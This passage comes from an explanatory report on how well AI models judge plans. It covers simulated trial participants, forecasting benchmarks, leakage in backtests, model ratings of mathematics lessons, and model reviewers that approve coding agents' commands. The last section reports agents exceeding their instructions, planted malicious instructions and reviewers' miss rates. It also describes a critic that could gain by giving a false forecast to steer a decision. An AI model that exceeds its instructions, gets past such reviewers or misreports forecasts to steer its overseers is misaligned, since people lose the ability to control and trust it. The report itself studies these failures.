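How researchers ask the question probably matters as much. A direct forecaster estimates the difference between two groups from a description of both. A simulator predicts the response of one person under one treatment at a time, so any error that depends on how the researchers worded the treatment ends up in the predicted effect. Suppose the error in each group's simulated vaccination rate has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 9 points, nearly twice the effect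 of the Swedish payment. In three of the four models that Batistoni's team tuned on related studies, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, whereas the treatment accounted for 0.2% of the variation in vaccination among real people.

A stronger simulator can still be wrong about the effect of a treatment. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments on the effect of telling people how widely others supported climate action. Its predicted effects on people's intentions passed three of four tests for closeness, but a forecast of no effect would have passed all four. On an index of beliefs about others' views, the information shifted the simulated participants by 0.065 standard deviations and the real ones by 0.351.

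The studies also measure different outcomes. In Ashokkumar's survey experiments, people read a text and then answered questions, which is close to what a language model does, whereas getting vaccinated requires a trip to a clinic. In Li and Ji's simulations, individual-level errors were 15 to 18 points for climate beliefs and policy support, and more than 40 for the one outcome that measured action.

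Finally, Vivalt and Ashokkumar's team combined hundreds of effects from many studies, whereas Batistoni's team had eight effects from two trials, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. A forecaster with moderate skill could do well on the first kind of test and look useless on the second. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one strong model the same unpublished trials in both forms. Until then, the evidence better supports asking a plan critic to compare whole plans than having it play the patients.

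### Ranking rival treatments in one trial

Even a good pooled result may not help a hospital choose. Suppose a test covers plans for several problems, such as missed appointments, vaccination and waiting lists, and plans for some of these problems typically have larger effects than plans for others. A critic might know the typical effect for each problem and nothing about the individual plans. If differences between the problems make up half of all the variation, this critic's correlation with the real effects is √0.5, or 0.71. If they make up four-fifths, it is 0.89. In both cases, the critic gives every plan for missed appointments the same score, so a hospital choosing among those plans gains nothing from it. (Pooled accuracy can also understate ranking skill, because shared errors cancel.)

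A model can predict clinical trial results fairly well without knowing which treatment was tested. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) asked models to predict 878 differences between treatment and comparison groups in 655 trials. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than the error from always predicting the average difference in earlier trials. When Koyun deleted everything that identified the treatment but kept the disease, the type of patient, the outcome measure and the type of comparison group, Sonnet 5's error was still 46% lower than that baseline.

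Most of Sonnet 5's accuracy therefore didn't depend on being told which drug the trial was testing. The remaining text contained some clues about the drug, since a smaller model could guess the drug's class 45% of the time. Sonnet 5 did use the drug's name when it was given, and swapping the two groups reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of cases. A conventional machine-learning model trained on earlier trials did slightly better with the treatment hidden than with it shown.

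Even the part that depends on the drug may come partly from memory, because Sonnet 5 could have seen results from any of these trials in training. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with an earlier training cutoff, Koyun found 217 comparisons that it could not have seen. On those, naming the treatment reduced the error by 1%, with a 95% interval from −10% to 12%, so it is unclear whether naming the treatment helps when the model can't have seen the results. Sonnet 5 was also overconfident, as its 90% ranges contained the result only 70% of the time.

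*DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly predicts whether one group in a trial will do significantly better than another. This is closer to choosing a plan, and the answer is hard to guess because about half of the 14,451 drug trials in the study had missed their main objectives. The system starts from the known result of a similar past trial. It then changes the number of participants, the treatment and the outcome measure one at a time, and a language model updates the predicted result after each change. This worked better than asking the model for the answer in one step. Combining predictions that started from different past trials helped further, but repeating the process from the same past trial didn't give the same benefit.

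Megastudies are the most natural test of ranking, because each one compares its treatments on the same outcome. But a correlation across all 606 effects in Ashokkumar's archive doesn't show how well GPT-4 ranked the treatments within each megastudy. Even a high correlation within one study isn't always evidence that a model can rank plans. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of a single large experiment, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts. But that experiment was about emotions, gender and how people perceive each other, and the many effects it measured didn't come from alternative ways of reaching one goal.

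Li and Ji's results for 11 competing interventions suggest how a critic's ranking could go wrong. Among the human participants, an intervention's effect on climate beliefs was almost unrelated to its effect on behaviour (correlation −0.03). GPT-4o-mini's errors about treatment effects were smallest when it was prompted to reason from the psychological theory, but its predicted effects on beliefs and behaviour then had a correlation of 0.82. A critic that works this way would recommend the most persuasive message to someone who wanted to change behaviour.

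Batistoni and colleagues report every model's prediction for every treatment, so readers can work out which treatment each model would have chosen. The payment had the largest effect in Sweden. In Ghana the two cash incentives did about equally well, so either counts as a correct choice in the table.

| Source of the forecast | Typical error, Sweden (points) | Ranked the payment first | Typical error, Ghana (points) | Ranked a cash incentive first |
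|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 0 of 5 | 2.0–44.5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tuned on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 2 of 4 | 1.1–22.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 0 of 4, and one tie | 6.1–13.3 | 1 of 4 |
| Tuned on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 4 of 4 | 3.8–8.3 | 4 of 4 |
| The pilot's own estimates, with no model | 1.7 | Yes | 11.9 | Yes |

The size of a model's errors was a poor guide to whether it chose the best treatment. Three of the models tuned on the Swedish pilot ranked the treatment without reminders first. That treatment had the worst measured result of the five, lowering vaccination by 2.1 points, so choosing it over the payment would give a regret of 6.8 points. One model tuned on related studies had a typical error of 19.1 points but still chose the payment, the best treatment, because it exaggerated the payment's effect more than the others'.

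The models trained on both sources chose well in both trials, but picking the treatment with the best pilot result would also have worked. The four models also learned from the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent successes. GPT-4o, which had no such training, ranked the health message first in Ghana and predicted that both cash incentives would reduce vaccination.

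Because models often exaggerate effects, some researchers propose using them only to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such a ranking is coarser than it looks. A model may reliably separate a cash payment from a leaflet and still order five leaflets almost at random. Researchers can measure how coarse the rankings are in a given field. The paper suggests that laboratories routinely report how they used a model to choose interventions, along with the subsequent human results. A hospital group could do the same by saving a critic's ranking of its reminder texts before sending each text to a random share of patients.

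## Forecasting world events, and forecasts that depend on an action

Most plans never get a randomised trial, so a hospital may have to judge a critic by its record on other predictions. Forecasting tournaments provide the largest such record. Forecasters predict, for example, whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. They each give a probability before anyone knows the answer, which rules out leakage.

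The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are much easier than others.

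### Models against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

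They caught up slightly early, as the institute announced in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The data don't show that it is less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41), or that systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions are more like plans than the benchmark's other questions because they often concern one-off events, while the others ask about regularly published data such as economic statistics.

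The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this fixed baseline in *Not So Fast*. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about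 six months behind the specialised systems.

Parity on market questions is less impressive than it sounds, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price, and no such price exists for a hospital's plan. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given and that none, including Cassi and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

Forecasters of both kinds have also done badly at predicting progress in AI, a subject with few precedents. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, but he says forecasters underestimate AI progress in this way every year.

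### Search, averaging and hedging

A forecasting system's score depends on much more than its language model. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured what each part of their system contributed and found that search had the largest effect. On 64 market questions that were still open when the system answered, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better), and the latter is worse than always answering 50%. A plan critic without this year's staffing and referral figures may forecast just as badly.

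Averaging several runs of the same system also helps. If two runs give 40% and 80% for an event that happens, their scores average 0.20, while the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16. On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114.

Choosing among the runs worked much less well. When a model read all ten forecasts and chose one, it scored 0.1191, compared with 0.1199 for a single forecast. A model that first searched for facts to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125. This is weak evidence that critics gain little from only reading and comparing finished proposals.

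The last step corrects for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that models pull their forecasts towards 50%, for instance saying 60% when 85% would be right. Their correction, called Platt scaling, stretches the forecasts away from 50%:

logit(corrected forecast) = √3 × logit(original forecast).

This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. The complete system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters.

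The correction keeps plans in the same order but changes the gaps between their forecasts. Forecasts of 55% and 60% become 59% and 67%, so a 5-point advantage grows to 8 points. The correction suits only hedged forecasts, so it would not suit GPT-4's predictions of survey effects, which were exaggerated.

For rare disasters the same correction could be dangerous. Stretching would turn a critic's correct 2% estimate of the risk of an infection outbreak into 0.1%. Rare events need their own correction, but they happen too seldom in tournaments to work one out. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds, which can be replayed 1,000 times from the same point to find an event's true probability. In a city-building game, 24 models forecast events whose true probability averaged 1.5%, and each model's average forecast was between 5% and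 30%. (Picking questions because their true probability is low makes any imperfect forecaster's estimates look too high, but probably not by this much.) Models can also underestimate extremes. On historical US measles data, models gave the level that they thought epidemics had only a 25% chance of exceeding. Epidemics exceeded it 82% of the time.

### When the answers leak into the test

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often test models on past questions and tell them to ignore anything that happened later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this goes wrong. Sometimes a model can work out the answer just from knowing that the question has been resolved. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question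 already has an answer, it must be no. At least 3.8% of one published question set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another were trivial for the same reason.

Search engines also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained such leaks. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had several suspicious results worsened their score by only 0.0007, so leakage explains little of their success.

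Even a little leakage can matter on a particular question, however. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift from the forecast the model would have made without it towards the true answer. If the forecast moves a fraction w of the way, its squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error.

Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check isn't enough on its own, because a model also legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff. Four of five models failed the check even though all the questions resolved after their training ended. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar model that can't have seen the answers.

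### When circumstances choose the plan

Suppose markets are good half the time, and a firm adopts a bold plan only then. It succeeds 60% of the time in good markets and 40% of the time in bad ones, when it keeps its usual plan. The bold plan has no effect on success in either market.

Someone who asks "If the firm adopts the bold plan next year, will it succeed?" should get the answer 60%. For the usual plan the answer is 40%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if the board imposed the bold plan whatever the market, the chance of success would be

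P(success | do(bold plan)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%,

and it would be 50% for the usual plan too. A critic that subtracts one conditional forecast from the other credits the plan with 20 percentage points when its effect is zero.

Tournament scoring reinforces the mistake. In the years when the firm adopts the bold plan, a forecast of 60% has a better expected Brier score (0.24) than a forecast of 50% (0.25), so a model trained on such questions would learn to answer 60%. The bias can also make a good plan look bad. If hospitals call in outside experts mainly when their waiting lists are growing out of control, the condition "if the trust calls in experts" is a sign of trouble, even if the experts help.

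Knowing the circumstances solves the problem in the firm's case. Once the critic knows the market is good, it should forecast 60% for both plans, and the apparent effect disappears. More generally, the two kinds of forecast agree when nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome (*Outcome-Aware Agents*, 2026).

Alexander describes a way to use this, in which a model could forecast the outcome for every combination of relevant circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a model. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if an important circumstance is missing, and some are hard to list. For example, boards may choose ambitious plans when they trust their surgeons, but no public report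 would record that trust. The method also fails if the list includes things the plan changes, because holding those fixed hides part of the plan's effect.

The question can also state that someone imposes the plan. The forecasting company FutureSearch offers separate functions for the two questions and, in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, tells customers to use the causal one for choices they control. The causal question is the right one to ask a plan critic, but offering the function doesn't show that its answers are accurate.

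### Replaying a world to score a conditional forecast

According to Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement. The institute was preparing a new benchmark.

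Simulated worlds provide the most detailed results so far. Lee's team played eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, up to turn 60. Models read a report on each game and forecast later events. The team then gave them one true fact about the game's future and had them forecast again. The team could compare the new forecast with how often the event happened in replays of the game where that fact was true.

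When the fact mattered, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction (86% to 94% of the time). But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The typical error (root mean square) was about 34 percentage points. Simply forecasting the event's average frequency in other games gave an error of about 25 points, and no model did better. A forecaster that ignored the fact but knew the event's true overall probability would have been off by 12 points, so most of the error was already there before the models learned the fact.

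This is weaker evidence against plan critics than it seems, because errors common to two plans' forecasts cancel when the plans are compared. The models also never saw the replays that produced the averages, and they ran on their lowest reasoning settings.

Lee and colleagues also tested imposed actions, using a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. On day 21, a quarter, half or nearly all of the population received a vaccine, and 23 models forecast the number of new infections. All of them beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that forecast was easy to beat because the vaccine cut the risk of infection from each exposure by 95%. Without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic equation that used the same information.

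Neither test shows whether models avoid the mistake in the firm example. In the FreeCiv test, models learned facts that had arisen naturally, while in the epidemic test, the researchers imposed the vaccine. A direct test would include questions about the same action in the same world, both when it arises naturally and when researchers impose it. An earlier pilot by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) imposed changes in FreeCiv, such as a new government, but had no matching questions about governments that changed naturally.

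### Forecasts that contradict each other

Researchers can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other before the events happen. For example, the chance that a trust hires more surgeons and its waiting list falls must equal the chance that it hires them multiplied by the chance that the list falls if it does. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this rule and nine others. OpenAI's o1-mini clearly broke this rule on 41% of market-based questions and 66% of news-based ones. A violation counted as clear if it was at least about as bad as giving two rival candidates a combined 110% chance of winning.

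The tested models that broke this rule less also forecast better, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market-based questions. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% passes several of the consistency checks.

Newer models are more consistent, though to varying degrees. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models followed the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional probabilities. Two came within about 2 percentage points of satisfying it on average. Others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so averaging more answers wouldn't remove them.

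Consistency checks can't detect the firm's problem, because the misleading forecasts satisfy this rule exactly (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%). A critic could pass every consistency check and still recommend a plan that has no effect.

### Scoring the plan nobody chose

If a trust asks a critic about three rival plans and carries out one, the trust can score only one of the three forecasts. That score measures how well the critic predicted what happened after the plan was carried out, but it doesn't show how much of that the plan caused.

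Scoring only the chosen plan can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses this problem for markets that always select the action with the best forecast. Suppose a critic's honest forecasts are a 60% chance of success for plan A and 5% for plan B. If it reports them, the trust chooses A and the critic's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead reports 4% for A, the trust chooses B and the expected score is 0.05. The critic gets a better (lower) score by steering the trust to a plan that will probably fail, and nobody can test its false forecast for A because the trust never carries out that plan.

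Choosing partly at random removes this incentive. Every plan must have some chance of selection, and the trust divides the chosen plan's score by that chance, so the score for a plan with a 5% chance is multiplied by 20. The critic then can't gain by changing which plan the trust picks. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the trust sometimes has to carry out a plan it expects to be worse. Giving such plans a smaller chance makes this rarer, but it also makes the scores more erratic.

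Choosing at random also removes the link between plans and circumstances. If the firm had tossed a coin each year to choose its plan, the bold plan and the usual one would each have succeeded 50% of the time. Nearly all the treatment-effect forecasts that Vivalt scored have this advantage because they concerned randomised trials.

A single hospital makes too few decisions to learn much this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in success rate between two plans that each succeed about half the time, a group of hospitals would need to make roughly 780 decisions by coin toss. If they tried the less favoured plan only 5% of the time, they would need about 4,100 decisions. If they tossed a coin only when the critic rated two plans about equally, they would give up little by the critic's own estimate, and they would be testing its ranking where they most need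 to know whether it is informative.

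## Evidence from practice: classroom ratings and reviews of agents' actions

Few workplaces keep records that link a judgement of someone's work to its results a year later, but one collection of American mathematics lessons does. It contains transcripts from fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms (ages 9 to 11), experts' ratings of the lessons, and estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned. In a March 2026 study, researchers had 16 language models rate the transcripts, then compared the models' ratings with the experts' ratings and with the pupils' learning. The models often gave higher ratings to teachers whose pupils learned less.

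Software companies now use language models to review AI agents' actions before they are carried out. In their developers' tests, these reviewers catch most harmful actions. But this is easier than judging plans, because an action like deleting a database does immediate damage that anyone can recognise.

### Sixteen models rate mathematics lessons

Each model read a short segment of a lesson and scored the teaching on seven items from two standard observation forms, using a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 7. For one item, for example, the model judged whether the teacher got to the root of a pupil's misunderstanding or only corrected the procedure. Wang (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, had used the same test lessons and prompts to see whether ChatGPT could advise teachers. In that study, 82% of ChatGPT's suggestions recommended something the teacher was already doing.

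*When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) notes that developers of such rating systems usually check them only against expert labels. The study also used value-added scores, which compare a class's test results at the end of the year with what its pupils' earlier results would predict. Each teacher had two scores, one from the state test and one from a test with no consequences attached. Leakage is unlikely, because neither these scores nor the expert ratings are easy to find online or to match with the transcripts.

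The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They focused on four of the seven items. After a correction for noise in the tests, the experts' own ratings correlated with learning at only 0.03 to 0.14. At 0.14, a rater would order 57 of every 100 pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

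The models did worse than this low standard. When they rated how pupils' errors were dealt with, a typical model's ratings had a correlation of about −0.15 with learning, equivalent to ordering 42 or 43 of every 100 pairs correctly. Ratings that were closer to the experts' did not correlate better with learning. Some older or smaller models' ratings agreed less with the experts' but correlated slightly better with learning, apparently because these models weren't following the rating instructions. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

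Combining models often made the ratings worse. Weighting each model's vote by its score on a test of teaching knowledge lowered the correlation with learning from −0.15 to −0.28 for dealing with errors. Among only the lessons that three models rated identically, the correlation for behaviour management was below −0.2.

This would be expected if the models share a misleading idea of good teaching. Suppose half the variation in each model's ratings comes from a shared idea whose correlation with learning is −0.20, and the other half is random. One model's ratings then have a correlation of −0.14 with learning, and the average of three models' ratings has a correlation of −0.17, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the shared variation. The ensemble result therefore follows mostly from the negative correlations and the models' similarity, and adds little separate evidence that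 the ratings are harmful.

The researchers also adjusted the value-added scores for differences between districts, classes and teachers. The average correlation across models was then negative for all seven items.

| What the models rated | Average correlation with adjusted learning gains | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
| Dealing with pupils' errors | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
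| Teacher's explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precision of mathematical language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Positive classroom climate | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Classroom dialogue | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

### Why agreement with experts guarantees so little

It may seem odd that a model could resemble the experts and still get the sign wrong. But when the experts themselves barely track the result, agreeing with them hardly constrains a critic. If a is the correlation between the critic and the experts, and b the correlation between the experts and the result, the critic's correlation with the result can lie anywhere in the range

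ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

This holds for ordinary correlations, but not exactly for Kendall's tau. If b = 0.14 and a critic agrees with the experts at 0.90, which most developers would consider high, the critic's correlation with learning could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.56. The agreement would have to exceed 0.99 to guarantee a positive correlation.

A hospital trust has the same problem if it tests a critic by asking whether experienced managers agree with its scores. Their agreement is useful only to the extent that they can tell which plans work, and few of them will have seen a plan compared with what would have happened without it.

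### How much of the classroom result survives

Noise is a good explanation for the experts' weak correlations. A few minutes of one lesson are a tiny sample of a year's teaching, and value-added scores are uncertain too. The researchers say these scores are about as accurate as predictions of a baseball pitcher's results from one season to the next. Noise explains the models' negative correlations less well, because random noise pulls a correlation towards zero and reverses it only by chance. Chance is still a possible explanation, though, because all 16 models rated the same lessons, which makes their 16 negative correlations much weaker evidence than if they had come from 16 separate sets of lessons.

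A systematic problem could also reverse the sign. Shoji, Coen and Place found that, of the teaching dimensions human observers rate, classroom management has the strongest and most consistent relationship with value-added scores. The models did worst on this dimension, possibly because they had only transcripts. In a well-run classroom the teacher may hardly need to mention behaviour, so a transcript full of clear instructions about it could come from a class that is hard to control.

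The adjusted figures in the table are less trustworthy than their narrow intervals suggest. The adjustment removes differences in teachers' mathematical knowledge, among other things. If knowledgeable teachers explain things better and their pupils learn more as a result, a critic should get credit for recognising good explanations, but the adjustment removes some of that credit.

There is also some evidence in the other direction. *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) averaged each teacher's scores over several segments and lessons, which reduces the noise. Two models trained for the task gave scores for explanations that were positively related to pupils' test results, though the associations in the study were generally weak. (These were results at the end of teaching, so they may partly reflect what the pupils already knew.)

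The study doesn't show that language models can't forecast learning, mainly because nobody asked the 16 models to do so. They were asked only to rate one teaching practice. In Vivalt's tests on economics trials, models asked directly for the size of an effect did fairly well, so a model asked which of two classes would learn more might beat these ratings. The 16 models were also not the latest, and some were from the GPT-3.5 generation.

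The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the squared gap between each rating and the teacher's value-added score came from the lesson, the item, the model, the prompt and their combinations. They concluded that choosing a different model or prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of this variation. Not all of the remaining 85% is error that the models share. About 19% came from how a particular model handled a particular item in a particular lesson, and another 24% was specific to single ratings or random. The lesson and the item, which are the same for every model, accounted for about 14%.

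When the researchers kept track of whether each rating was too high or too low, the share that came from particular combinations of lesson and item rose from 4% to 12%. The models therefore tend to err in the same direction on the same material.

Most of the gap between the ratings and a year's learning would remain whoever did the rating. If both measures are standardized, the average squared gap is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. That is 2.00 for random ratings, 1.72 for a rater with a correlation of 0.14, and 2.30 for one with a correlation of −0.15. Even a good choice of model could shrink the gap only a little, because no rating of a few minutes' teaching closely predicts a year's learning.

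The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion that counts against plan critics: scores can look sensible to experts but be useless, or even misleading, for choosing what works. Agreement among several models didn't reveal the problem. A developer could find it only by comparing the scores with results, which in this case took a year of teaching and two sets of tests.

### Reviewers that approve agents' actions

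Coding agents run commands on a computer, and some commands can delete data or send it to the wrong place. Developers first had agents ask users to approve risky commands, but this turned out to be a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now send these requests to a second model instead of the user.

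Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast first check is deliberately too strict and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The reviewer then reasons about the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but lets more harmful actions through.

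Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where most commands run without review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer, which refused seven. In four of the seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue.

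The developers' published error rates come from very different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

| Developer | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Anthropic | 1,053 trials with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | |
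| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests |
| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads | 0.7% | |

The highest miss rate comes from the only real cases. There were only 52 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most refusals can be mistaken when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then of every 10,000 actions, a reviewer with Anthropic's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate would stop about eight harmful ones, miss two, and block 40 harmless ones. Each false alarm does little harm, because the agent can usually try another way.

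In Anthropic's experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the model reviewer did. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewer refused the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' own work wasn't at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests, and a model doesn't tire in this way.

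### Predicting a consequence or matching a rule

These reviewers partly predict an action's consequences and partly check it against rules. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to judge an action by its real-world impact, then compare it with more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, allow for listed exceptions, and check whether the user asked for it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar combination, in which the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a riskier one that the user has sufficiently authorised. The reviewers have to predict what a command will do in the next few seconds, but seldom what will follow from it next month.

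In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it, so even this small amount of prediction was not usually the problem.

An independent test showed the same weakness on a larger scale. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with vague limits. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear up old files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that the answer key did not allow. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and were not detectably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

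These figures are much worse than the developers' own, but they mostly reflect missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands contained the rule that forbade the action. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked 2% to 3% of permitted ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't help as much. Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the reviewers, and in 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action.

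The reviewer sometimes let its prediction override the user's rules. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer judged 76 forbidden actions to be poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because it expected the damage to be small or reversible. These approvals went against the user's rules, although they may be reasonable for a critic that weighs consequences.

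Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested the predictions more directly. They built 102 tasks in which a requested command would destroy a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command but different code behind the command. A reviewer that saw only the conversation let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When a model first predicted the command's effects from the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

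When the reviewer saw the actual result of running the command in a copy of the system, the harm rate was 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of twins. Predictions helped the reviewer stop more harm, but left it too uncertain to let harmless commands through. A critic with that weakness would also reject many good plans.

### Immediate harm and slow benefit

The developers' error rates also partly measure agreement with people. Anthropic's 52 real cases are ones that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, and OpenAI counted false alarms among requests that users had approved. Agreement with people proved uninformative in the classroom, where an expert who has watched a good lesson doesn't know what the pupils will remember later. It is more trustworthy here because people can recognise the result of an agent's action. For example, an engineer who finds a production database empty knows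 that something went wrong.

Quick results also let developers correct a reviewer. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, showed Anthropic attacks that its reviewer had missed. Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The pilot took two weeks, whereas one round of the same process in a school would take at least a year.

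Evidence about actual damage is harder to find, even for agents. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This supports the reviewer, but users mostly chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, a possible bias that random assignment would remove.

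Reviewers of agents also seldom have to work out what would have happened without the agent's action, because files, like the blocks in Blocksworld, rarely change by themselves. Pupils, by contrast, learn something under almost any teacher. Refusing an action is usually a safe default for a reviewer, but refusing treatment isn't one for a hospital.

A trust could still use such a reviewer while carrying out a plan. If an agent tried to remove 3,000 patients from the waiting list without contacting them, a reviewer with clear rules would probably stop it. It would help much less in choosing between screening referrals and bringing in expert teams, because every step of both plans could be permitted and harmless.

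## What a second opinion is worth when errors are shared

A second reviewer could catch some of the harmful actions that Anthropic's reviewer missed, but how many depends on how often the two would miss the same ones.

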